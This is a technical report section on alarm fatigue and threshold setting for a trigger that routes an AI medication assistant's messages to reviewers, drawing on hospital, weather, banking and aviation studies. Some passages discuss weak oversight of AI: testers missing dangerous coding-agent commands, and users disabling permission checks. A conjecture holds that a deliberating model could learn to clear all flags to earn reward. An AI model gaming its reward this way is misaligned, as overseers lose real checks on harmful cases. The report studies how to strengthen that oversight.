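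A hospital that wants fewer false alarms can often begin with a handful of alerts. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One was meant to identify inpatients with suicidal thoughts, and staff overrode it 98 percent of the time. It responded to diagnoses such as depression anywhere on a patient's list of problems, even if the patient had come to hospital for another reason. Another alert, about isolating patients with infections, began to fire much more often in April 2023 after the hospital ended its rule that everyone wear a mask, although the alert's programming had not changed. Experts reviewed the eight most stable of the 11 alerts and attributed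 four to regulatory requirements, so even an alert that staff nearly always override may be hard to remove.

Turning off an alert for everyone can also be unsafe. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, examined whether a hospital could turn off such alerts everywhere. This was a problem because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs, and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients. An alert that a specialist does not need may prevent a mistake by someone else. A narrower rule, such as suppressing an allergy alert only for patients who have already tolerated the drug, avoids some of this risk.

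Some evidence supports dividing alerts into tiers. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared a hospital that displayed alerts differently according to severity with one that displayed them all in the same way. Doctors complied with 29 percent of moderately severe alerts at the tiered hospital and 10 percent at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100 percent at the tiered hospital and 34 percent at the other, but the tiered system did not let doctors override these alerts. The study measured compliance, so it doesn't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

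Short delays can remove many bedside monitor alarms because many problems end by themselves. In one San Francisco cardiac unit, 91 percent of alarms about a possible shortage of blood to the heart lasted a minute or less, although the diagnostic criterion requires a change lasting at least a minute. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87 percent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). Görges and colleagues (2009) calculated that a 19-second delay in an intensive care unit would have removed about two-thirds of the observed alarms that staff ignored or that led to no useful action. These figures do not show that nurses respond faster when there are fewer alarms, or that a delay is safe for a patient whose heart has stopped.

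Instructions for staff may help too. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9 percent of alarms before an alarm manual was introduced and 46.9 percent afterward. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs, and then acting on the cause or telling a doctor.

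The evidence is strongest that these remedies reduce interruptions, weaker that they improve people's responses, and weakest that they prevent harm. Limits on alarms per operator and the requirement that each alarm have a defined action are based mostly on practical experience.

### Designing flags for human reviewers

Suppose the medication assistant sends its flags to human reviewers. At the threshold calculated earlier, it flags about 36,000 of every million messages. If reviewers spent one minute on each flag, they would need 600 hours per million messages and would see about one target case an hour. At six alarms an hour, the rate EEMUA 191 lists as acceptable, they would need 6,000 hours. Neither rate is a measured limit for this job, but the tenfold difference matters when the designer estimates how much reviewer time each deliberation takes. An estimate of one minute per flag will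 be too low if reviewers need regular breaks or other work to stay attentive.

Before raising the threshold for all messages, the designer should find out where the false alarms come from. A single faulty rule might flag "leaves her tablets" as a refusal in messages about a mother who keeps them on the kitchen table. Unlike raising the threshold, correcting that rule would spare reviewers thousands of flags without making the trigger less sensitive to actual refusals.

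If a son asks four questions about the same tablets, the trigger could flag his conversation once and add the later messages to the same item. It should raise a new flag only if he adds something relevant, such as that his mother spat the tablets out. Suppressing every later flag would be dangerous, because a reviewer may have cleared the first message before any sign of a refusal. The rule for suppressing allergy alerts after earlier doses does not carry over, because the assistant's earlier answers to the son are not evidence that his mother came to no harm.

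Each flag should also specify what the reviewer needs to find out. "Possible moral issue" leaves the reviewer to work out the problem, while a flag such as "Ask why she leaves her tablets before explaining how to crush them" includes both the uncertainty and the action. If nobody can name an action that a kind of flag should lead to, the designer should consider logging those flags instead of interrupting a reviewer. The designer can also rank flags by urgency as well as harm, so that a question about tonight's heart tablets comes before one about next month's vitamins.

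The assistant could introduce a similar short delay by asking the son why his mother isn't taking her tablets, and sending the case to a reviewer only if his answer doesn't settle the matter. If he replies that she has had trouble swallowing since a stroke, the case would not need review. The assistant would have to withhold the instructions for crushing the tablets while it waits.

During a surge of similar messages, the trigger could group them so that reviewers can deal with the common cause once, for instance by approving a safe standard reply. Reviewers would still need to read each message that mentions a refusal individually. If the designer has to suppress a class of flags temporarily, the change should have an end date and a named person responsible, and reviewers should keep reading a random sample of the suppressed messages. Otherwise, missed cases would go unrecorded, as they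 did at Guam.

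## Allowing for responders who stop heeding alarms

The threshold formula assumes that reviewers give every flag their full attention. To relax this assumption, let r be the share of flags that they heed, and suppose they clear the rest without thinking. Every flag still takes up a reviewer's time, but a hit prevents harm only if the reviewer heeds it:

net benefit = (r × aH × hits) − (c × all flags)

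For the medication assistant, aH is 200 and c is 1. The next table compares the best threshold under full attention, 1.81, with a stricter one of 2.5, assuming that reviewers heed fewer flags when precision is lower. The values of r below 1 are illustrative, not measured.

| Threshold score | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Net benefit if r = 1 | Illustrative r | Net benefit at that r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
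| 1.81 | 577 | 35,400 | 1.6% | 79,400 | 0.5 | 21,700 |
| 2.50 | 309 | 6,200 | 4.7% | 55,200 | 0.8 | 42,900 |

If reviewers heeded every flag, the looser threshold would clearly be better, but with these values of r the stricter one is better. Reviewers still heed more target cases at the looser threshold, 288 compared with 247, but the extra 41 take about 29,400 more reviews. The better choice depends on how far r falls. If r is 0.8 at the stricter threshold, the looser one remains better as long as reviewers heed more than 68 percent of its flags.

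Inattention raises the best threshold in two ways. First, a flag that reviewers heed half the time is worth half as much, so a constant r of 0.5 would double the threshold probability from 0.5 to 1 percent. Second, each extra flag makes reviewers less likely to heed the hits that the trigger already catches. In the table, r falls by 0.3 over 29,400 extra flags, or by about 0.00001 per flag. Each extra flag therefore reduces prevented harm by about 0.6 when the trigger catches 309 hits and by about 1.2 when it catches 577, in addition to the 1 subtracted for its review. If r fell evenly with each extra flag, the best threshold would be about 2.25, with a net benefit of about 46,600.

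Reviewers may also save time on the flags they ignore. If ignored flags took no time, the net benefits at the reduced values of r would be 39,700 and 44,200. The stricter threshold would still be better, but only slightly.

### Weather warnings that people ignore

Weather forecasters face the same problem when they issue warnings. The standard rule is to warn when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy whose false alarms lead the villagers to ignore a real wolf. They suppose that six villagers lose a total of $60 worth of work by running to help, and that a wolf would kill sheep worth $600. The boy should then shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even if nine in ten of his shouts are false.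 The villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational they were.

In their model, the share of people who comply with a warning, q, depends on the probability threshold for issuing one, w:

q = w^λ

Here λ measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If λ is zero, everyone complies and the best threshold is the standard C ÷ L. The best threshold is 58 percent if λ is 1, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and precautions cost very little compared with the loss. The UK Met Office used 60 percent for its early warnings of severe weather. That looks far too high under the standard rule, but imperfect compliance could justify it.

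When C ÷ L was 0.01, a higher threshold helped most if people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms (λ of about 0.2) and high probabilities were common. The best threshold was then about 30 percent instead of 1 percent, and it cut the expected cost by more than half. The saving was below 5 percent when high probabilities were rare and people were very intolerant, because such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which forecasters can hardly ever give.

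The medication assistant's trigger rarely produces a high probability either. With λ at 0.2, reviewers would heed 35 percent of flags at a threshold of 1.81 and 46 percent at 2.5. If the cost of responding counts only when people comply, as Roulston and Smith assume, the looser threshold would still be slightly better, with a net benefit of 27,500 compared with 25,200. The best threshold would be about 2.05, but moving to it from 1.81 would increase the net benefit by less than 5 percent. If ignored flags take as much time as the others, the stricter threshold is much better, with a net benefit of 21,600 compared with 4,000. The designer therefore needs to find out both how many flags reviewers ignore and how long they spend on them.

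Roulston and Smith chose their compliance formula for convenience and say that the real relationship is poorly understood. They would prefer forecasters to state probabilities, because a plain warning contains hidden assumptions about the recipients' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. A trigger could likewise display its estimate with each flag, so that reviewers can skim a case at 0.5 percent and read one at 10 percent closely. This is unlikely to solve the whole problem, since Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite earlier studies in which numerical probabilities improved people's decisions but did not bring the full possible benefit.

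### The alarm and the person as one system

The villagers know only that the boy has shouted, but a reviewer can also read the son's message. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, use signal detection theory to analyse such an arrangement, treating an automatic alarm and the person who monitors it as one system. Each receives noisy evidence about the same situation, and their errors are partly correlated. Designers usually choose the setting that gives the alarm by itself the best combination of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods show that this setting is not the best for the alarm and the person together, and that designers can gain a great deal by taking the person's workload into account.

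*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how workload affects reviewers who approve the actions of coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no errors up to a fixed number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the system let through 57 percent of dangerous actions when it sent all 125 test actions to the reviewer, and 42 percent when it sent only 64 percent of the test actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed decline in reliability, so it cannot show how real reviewers behave.

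### Fines that make reports uninformative

People can have good reason to ignore reports even when they are not tired. In the United States, banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. The government may fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that prosecutors later treat as money laundering, but it does not fine banks for reporting innocent customers.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, a paper whose journal version appeared in 2011, models what happens when the fines are heavy. The bank examines each transaction and gets a signal that is usually right. Investigators see only whether the bank has filed a report, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows. The bank files one if staying silent has the higher expected cost:

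report when fine × chance that investigators would uncover the laundering × probability of laundering > cost of filing

In an invented example, 10 percent of transactions are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 80 percent of the time. The probability of laundering is then 31 percent after a suspicious signal and 2.7 percent after a reassuring one. Filing a report costs $100, and investigators would uncover 10 percent of unreported laundering. If we ignore the cost of examining transactions, a fine above $3,250 makes the bank report the suspicious transactions, and a fine above $37,000 makes it report the rest too.

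The share of reports that concern laundering is 31 percent with the lower fine but only 10 percent with the higher one. Since 10 percent is also the share among all transactions, even well-rested investigators would learn nothing from a report. Takáts shows that the chance of prosecuting laundering then falls to what it would be without any reports, even though the bank still pays to examine transactions and file the forms.

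Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, because every report makes the others less informative. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government would investigate more and a bank that didn't report would already run a greater risk of a fine.

The evidence from real banks is mixed. Takáts notes that fines in the United States rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and that banks then filed more reports while prosecutions fell. Other changes in those years could also explain this. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared changes in reporting at Italian banks and found that inspections led banks to file more reports, not just more low-quality ones. This suggests that stronger enforcement does not always dilute reports,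 although an inspection may put less pressure on a bank than the extreme fines in the model.

If managers blame the engineers who build a trigger only for missed cases, the engineers have the same incentive as the bank in Takáts's model. They will protect themselves by loosening the threshold, and reviewers will have to find the target cases among far more flags. Managers could counter this by charging the engineers' budget for every flag, much as Takáts's fee charges the bank for every report. Sending reviewers the score with each flag would also help, since the problem arises in Takáts's model because a report contains no detail.

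### Tornado warnings and air traffic alerts

Field studies disagree about whether people respond less after many false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado followed (100 percent minus precision). After adjustment for other factors, when the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

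The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer notice. Simmons and Sutter concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. This would be expected if its threshold was already near the best setting. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters later used a higher threshold and became more likely to miss tornadoes.

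Casualty figures do not show who took shelter, so a weaker response to warnings is only one possible explanation. Surveys have not found this weaker response. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75 percent of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In the four surveys it analyses, covering 4,162 people in the south-eastern states, the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. People's own estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the true figure, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. However, surveys rely on what people say they do, and people may overstate how carefully they respond.

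Air traffic controllers do not seem to have responded less to true alerts either. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close together. Of these, 45 percent were false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that responses were slower. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covered 497 alerts at five facilities and found no link between false alerts and aircraft coming too close.

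The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so the alert served as a backup. A reviewer who handles the medication assistant's flags usually learns that a conversation exists only from the flag. More than half of the controllers' alerts were also true, compared with 1.6 percent of the assistant's flags. The finding therefore gives little reassurance about a trigger with very low precision.

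The share of useless alerts also depends on how "useless" is defined. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) judged alerts partly by how long they lasted and whether the controller responded. They estimated that 62 percent of these conflict alerts and 91 percent of low-altitude warnings at the same kind of facility were nuisances.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes Joachim Meyer's distinction between *compliance*, how people respond when an alarm sounds, and *reliance*, how far they trust its silence. Many false alarms reduce compliance, while many misses reduce reliance, which leads people to check the situation themselves. For the medication assistant, r measures compliance. Correcting for low reliance requires someone to also read conversations that the trigger did not flag.

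In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie (2023) advises agencies that a single false alarm usually does not weaken the public's next response if people understand why it happened. Repeated false alarms are harder to excuse, though providing information afterwards can make people more willing to accept them. This may be another reason to make each flag specific.

A trial can easily overestimate r. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) analyses trials in which each person gets an algorithm's advice on a random selection of decisions. If fatigue builds up, someone who sees alerts for half of all decisions will be fresher than someone who sees them for every decision. The trial then overstates how useful the algorithm would be in full use, and in the paper's model this bias grows with the length of the trial. One way to avoid this is to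 keep each reviewer on the same setting throughout.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so, as with drug alerts, the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To measure directly how often people notice a dangerous request among harmless ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run even if the tester approved it.

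Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and its rate stayed the same regardless of session length.

The testers added almost nothing to the automated check. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116.

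Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that the automated check would become the default on most of its plans. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, which may have made them careless. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated check stopped harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have stopped 100 percent of the dangerous ones. It also does not say whether the position of the dangerous command was random, so the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

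In ordinary use, people reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval but only 3 percent of permission requests. This suggests that they are inattentive only to frequent, routine prompts, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 48 percent of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run practically any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

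Reviewing the medication assistant's flags would not be worthwhile if reviewers became as inattentive as these testers did. For the prevented harm to outweigh the time spent, reviewers must heed at least 31 percent of flags at a threshold of 1.81, or at least 11 percent at 2.5. The testers heeded 17 percent early on, which is enough only at 2.5, and 5 percent later, which is too low at either threshold. People whose whole job is to review flags might do much better, but the designer should check this before relying on human review.

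### When a model does the deliberating

A model does not tire as people do, and the steady performance of Anthropic's check is consistent with this. But a model can still fail to review cases if it lacks capacity. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?* (Arslan, 2026) describes a simulated hospital in which copies of the small model GPT-4o-mini assessed patients, allocated beds and audited the decisions. Patients came in pairs that differed only in a characteristic such as nationality or religion, so unequal treatment within a pair indicated bias.

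When the auditors could review everything, they caught 81.6 percent of biased decisions. When they were limited to one review per time step, they reviewed 65.6 percent of biased decisions and caught 85.7 percent of those. Arslan had expected the auditors' judgment to get worse under pressure, as studies of human auditors suggested, but only the number of reviews fell. The comparison rests on 70 biased decisions and a single model. Each audit was a separate call to the model, so earlier cases could not affect later ones. A model that worked through hundreds of flags in one long conversation might be influenced by its earlier verdicts.

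In the same simulation, a queue that put the riskiest decisions first raised the share reviewed from 65.6 to 91.7 percent without extra capacity. For the medication assistant, suppose there is time for only 10,000 of the 36,000 flags. Reviewers who ignored flags at random would heed about 160 of the 577 hits. A model that took the 10,000 highest-scoring flags would reach 367, as calculated earlier. Rationing by score therefore does less harm than random inattention, provided the scores are informative.

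The people who run the system may also lose patience with false alarms. They can switch deliberation off for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew ChatGPT's router for free users. A single product update can therefore reduce a machine's r from 1 to 0.

Training might also teach a model to ignore flags. Suppose the developer keeps training the deliberating model on past flags and rewards it for each correct verdict. At the threshold of 1.81, 98.4 percent of flagged cases are harmless, so a model that cleared every one would be right 98.4 percent of the time. The model assumed so far holds 80 percent of the target cases it receives and wrongly holds 2 percent of the harmless ones, so it would be right only 97.7 percent of the time. It would therefore earn less reward than a model that catches no target cases.

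This is still a conjecture, since no published experiment seems to have trained a deliberating model on mostly harmless flags and tested whether it learns to clear them. Two studies of simpler text classifiers give indirect support. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that ConfliBERT, a language model specialized in political conflict, detected 83.0 percent of cases in common categories but only 53.3 percent in rare ones. Its false-alarm rate was also lower for the rare categories, at 0.1 percent compared with 3.7 percent. These rates give a d′ of about 3.2 for the rare categories and 2.7 for the common ones, so the model separated the rare categories at least as well but behaved as if its threshold for them were much stricter. The paper itself attributes the poor results on rare categories to a lack of training examples.

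The other study, *Understanding the effects of language-specific class imbalance in multilingual fine-tuning* (2024), trained models on product reviews in which some languages had mostly low ratings and others mostly high ones. The models tended to predict low ratings for English, German and Chinese reviews and high ones for French, Spanish and Japanese, apparently because they had learned to use language as a clue. A deliberating model might similarly learn that flagged questions about medicines in food are nearly always harmless, and stop checking for the mother's refusal.

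The developer can reduce this risk by weighting each error by the harm it does. The losses used earlier were 250 for wrongly clearing a target case and 35 for wrongly holding a harmless one. With these losses, a model that clears everything loses an average of 4.0 per flag, while the model that holds 80 percent of the target cases loses 1.5 and would now earn the higher reward.

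## Measuring the trigger before use

This report has so far treated the d′ of the medication assistant's trigger (2) and the base rate (1 in 1,000) as known. A real tester has to estimate both, using three collections of messages: target cases, harmless lookalikes, and a random sample of ordinary traffic.

### Building the test set

The most informative lookalikes come in pairs that differ only in the morally relevant fact. For example, a son writes that his mother leaves her tablets because they stick in her throat, and asks whether he can crush them into her yoghurt. In the matching message, he asks the same question, but she leaves them because she has had enough of them. A trigger that responds to her reason will score the second message higher, while one that responds only to the crushed tablets will score both about the same.

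The two cases in a pair have to differ in the text that the trigger receives. If their messages are identical, no threshold can separate them, so the tester should count those pairs separately.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses matched prompts to find chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts made by minimally editing safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Llama 2 with its original instructions refused 38 percent of the safe prompts outright, including 24 of the 25 in a group about safe contexts such as video games. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were reacting to particular words. A Mistral model would have looked like the best in the test on the safe prompts alone, because it fully refused only 2 of the 250, but it also complied with even the most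 dangerous requests.

The set should also cover different kinds of case evenly. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues arranged their 1,000 moral vignettes in a grid of 50 combinations of moral concerns and four social settings, with about five vignettes in each cell. A grid for the medication assistant might vary who the medicine is for, the reason for not taking it, and how openly the message states that reason. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues favoured the clearest examples within each cell, which suited their purpose but would make a trigger look more sensitive than it is.

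The panel that labels the cases should check both versions in each pair, since an edit can change more than the writer intended. Shaw and colleagues caution that what counts as morally irrelevant is subjective and depends on context. For instance, if the writer describes the mother as "confused" in one version, her refusal may carry different weight.

### From test scores to error rates

Suppose the tester runs the trigger at its best threshold, 1.81, and gets these results.

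| Messages | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cases | 300 | 173 | 57.7% |
| Harmless lookalikes | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Random ordinary messages | 10,000 | 350 | 3.5% |

d′ is 2.0 for target cases against ordinary messages but only 0.7 for target cases against lookalikes, so this trigger is much better at recognizing questions about giving someone medicine than at recognizing a refusal. Repeating the count at every threshold gives an ROC curve for each comparison. If d′ varies a lot across thresholds, the scores do not follow bell curves of equal width, and the tester should use the ROC curve instead.

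Among the target cases and lookalikes, 173 of 263 flags are correct, a precision of 66 percent. That figure applies only to the test, because the tester chose to include equal numbers of each. In real use, where 1 in 1,000 messages is a target case, precision is 1.6 percent, based on the false-alarm rate for ordinary messages. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study patients and healthy people in proportions they choose. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* describes how to correct for it in studies that draw their subjects from a larger group.

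### Why hard test sets misstate ordinary error rates

Testers often collect difficult cases on purpose, because easy ones reveal little about how a system fails. OpenAI built the tests in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers, and it warned that "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." On a new set about delusions, psychosis and mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3 percent for the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model to 92.6 percent for the October version. On a set about emotional dependence on ChatGPT, the share rose from 50.7 to 97.6 percent.

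Such sets can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose the old and new versions of a system each fail on 2,000 of 100,000 sensitive conversations, with 500 failures in common. On a set built from the old version's failures, the old version scores 0 percent and the new one 75 percent, although they are equally good in ordinary use. The effect would be weaker for OpenAI's sets, which included some conversations that the August model handled acceptably. Failures on the two new sets fell by 90 and 95 percent, while OpenAI claims that its work on distress as a whole reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. Selecting conversations this way would produce a gap in that direction, although the figures may cover different kinds of response.

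Testers can use a collection of the medication trigger's past misses to check whether a new version catches them. To estimate sensitivity, however, they need target cases chosen without regard to how any version of the trigger scored them.

### How many target cases are needed

The two-stage check on Anthropic's coding agent missed 9 of 52 overeager actions, or 17 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is roughly 9 to 30 percent. At the reported false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, d′ could therefore be from about 3.2 to 4.0.

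A trigger that misses nothing in testing may still miss cases in use. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent target cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 percent once m is above about 3 ÷ n, so seeing no misses in 300 target cases supports a miss rate below about 1 percent. If 1 in 1,000 messages is a target case, a tester would need to read about 300,000 random messages to find 300 of them, which would take 5,000 hours at one minute per message.

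Most testers will therefore have to write many of their target cases, or look for them where they are more common, such as among messages from carers. They should not look only among messages the trigger has flagged, because its sensitivity on those is 100 percent by definition.

Different versions of one case do not count as independent cases. If a tester writes 100 stories in three wordings each, and the trigger treats all wordings of a story alike, finding no misses is evidence only that the miss rate is below 3 percent.

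The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because nearly every randomly sampled message is ordinary. In the test above, 350 flags among 10,000 messages give an interval of about 3.2 to 3.9 percent. The ten or so target cases probably among them barely affect this range.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

If the panel caps missed cases at 5 percent, lowering the threshold until the trigger misses no more than 5 percent of the target cases in the test does not ensure that it will meet the cap in use. A threshold fitted to one sample is about as likely to be too strict for future cases as too loose. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried the equivalent method on 1,000 simulated datasets, using two bell curves two standard deviations apart, as the medication trigger's are. Only about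 half of the resulting thresholds kept the true error rate within 5 percent.

Their remedy is to leave a safety margin. The tester sorts n target cases, none of them used to train the trigger, by score and sets the threshold so that the lowest m would pass. The chance that the true miss rate exceeds a cap α is then at most:

Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to m

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The sum is the probability of finding m or fewer misses if the true miss rate were exactly α. The tester picks the largest m that keeps this probability below a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percent. If even m = 0 fails, the sample is too small. With a 5 percent tolerance, testing a 5 percent cap on the miss rate requires at least 59 target cases, and testing a 1 percent cap requires at least 299.

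*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a weaker guarantee. It bounds the average error over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of test cases. For missed cases, the rule allows the largest number of misses, m, for which (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is no more than α. The next table compares the methods for 300 target cases and a 5 percent cap, with a d′ of 2 for the last column.

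| Method | Misses allowed among the 300 | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Typical false alarms per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the cap in the sample | 15 | 57% | 350,000 |
| Conformal risk control | 14 | 46% | 360,000 |
| Neyman–Pearson, 5% tolerance | 8 | 3% | 450,000 |

The Neyman–Pearson method suits a designer who will set one threshold and keep it, because a guarantee that holds only on average across possible samples doesn't protect against one unlucky sample. Conformal risk control, which gives that kind of average guarantee, makes more sense for someone who sets many thresholds, because the errors from lucky and unlucky samples average out. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested conformal risk control on images of growths in the gut, with a 10 percent cap on the share of each growth that the software missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average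 share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The stronger guarantee adds about 90,000 false alarms per million messages, and more labelled cases reduce that number. The trigger would typically raise about 550,000 false alarms with 59 labelled target cases and about 390,000 with 3,000. A designer who knew the curves exactly would still have to accept 361,000.

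When an event is rare, there can be too few cases to set a tight cap on misses. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded one. Their procedure reserves half of the rare cases for setting the threshold, and 30 cases are too few for a 5 percent cap, even at a tolerance of 10 percent. They suggested a cap of 20 percent on missed killings for a forecaster who would accept false alarms for up to 40 percent of the other observations.

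### When the guarantees fail

Both methods assume that future target cases resemble the ones in the test. Tong and colleagues require independent cases from the same distribution, and Angelopoulos and colleagues require *exchangeable* ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Constructed cases break this assumption. If writers produce all 300 target cases, the guarantee covers only messages that those writers would produce, and real sons may be less explicit.

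The assumption can also fail after release. Suppose a threshold of 0.36 meets the 5 percent cap on misses, but then a popular video recommends hiding tablets in yoghurt, and sons begin to ask about the recipe without mentioning their mothers' objections. If the average score of target cases falls from 2 to 1, the trigger will miss 26 percent of them at the same threshold. More target cases alone would not break the guarantee, which concerns only the miss rate.

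Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the promised limit loosens as the new cases diverge from the old ones. They also describe a correction that gives more weight to the kinds of test cases that have become more common. The tester can estimate the weights from unlabelled messages, but the correction works only if similar messages are as likely as before to be target cases. It would not help if "she's being fussy" used to mean that a mother disliked the taste and now usually means that she has refused.

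Wrong labels can also make the trigger raise far more false alarms than it needs to. If one of the 59 "target cases" is actually a harmless message with a very low score, the Neyman–Pearson method will set the threshold low enough to flag it. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) confirms that the original method becomes too conservative when labels are unreliable, and proposes a version that adjusts for label errors.

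Conformal risk control also assumes that a looser threshold never makes the measured loss worse. A looser threshold never misses more cases, but it may increase harm, since reviewers who receive more flags may heed fewer of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) develops guarantees that do not need the assumption. A designer applying them to harm would still need data on how reviewers behave at different thresholds.

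### Comparing triggers when the cost ratio is uncertain

A trigger can meet its guarantee on missed cases and still not be worth using. To judge whether it is, the tester needs its net benefit, which depends on how many needless deliberations are as bad as one missed case. The panel members' answers ranged from 200 to 1,500. The tester can calculate the net benefit across that whole range, using a method that *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced for medical prediction models.

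Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the method with a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold probability is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, so missing a cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Their formula is:

net benefit = (sensitivity × base rate) − (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × w)

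Here w is the odds at the threshold probability. For the medication assistant, a threshold probability of 0.5 percent makes w equal to 1 ÷ 199. The trigger has 577 hits and 35,400 false alarms per million messages, so its net benefit is 577 − 35,400 ÷ 199, or 399. This is as good as catching 399 target cases with no false alarms. The earlier figure of 79,400 is the same benefit measured in deliberations instead of target cases (399 × 199).

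Suppose a simple rule flags phrases such as "spits them out" or "won't take them". It catches 45 percent of target cases and flags 0.5 percent of ordinary messages. The next table gives the net benefit per million messages, with the scoring trigger set to its best threshold in each row. Never deliberating has a net benefit of zero.

| Needless deliberations worth one missed case | Threshold probability | Scoring trigger | Phrase rule | Deliberate on everything |
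|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.50% | 399 | 425 | −4,020 |
| 500 | 0.20% | 565 | 440 | −1,002 |
| 1,500 | 0.07% | 744 | 447 | 334 |

A decision curve plots these columns as lines. The phrase rule is better only if one missed case counts for less than about 240 deliberations. The panel can therefore choose the scoring trigger without settling on an exact number, unless it leans towards the bottom of its range. The phrase rule has the higher d′, at 2.45, but it has only one setting, whereas the designer can loosen the scoring trigger as missed cases count for more.

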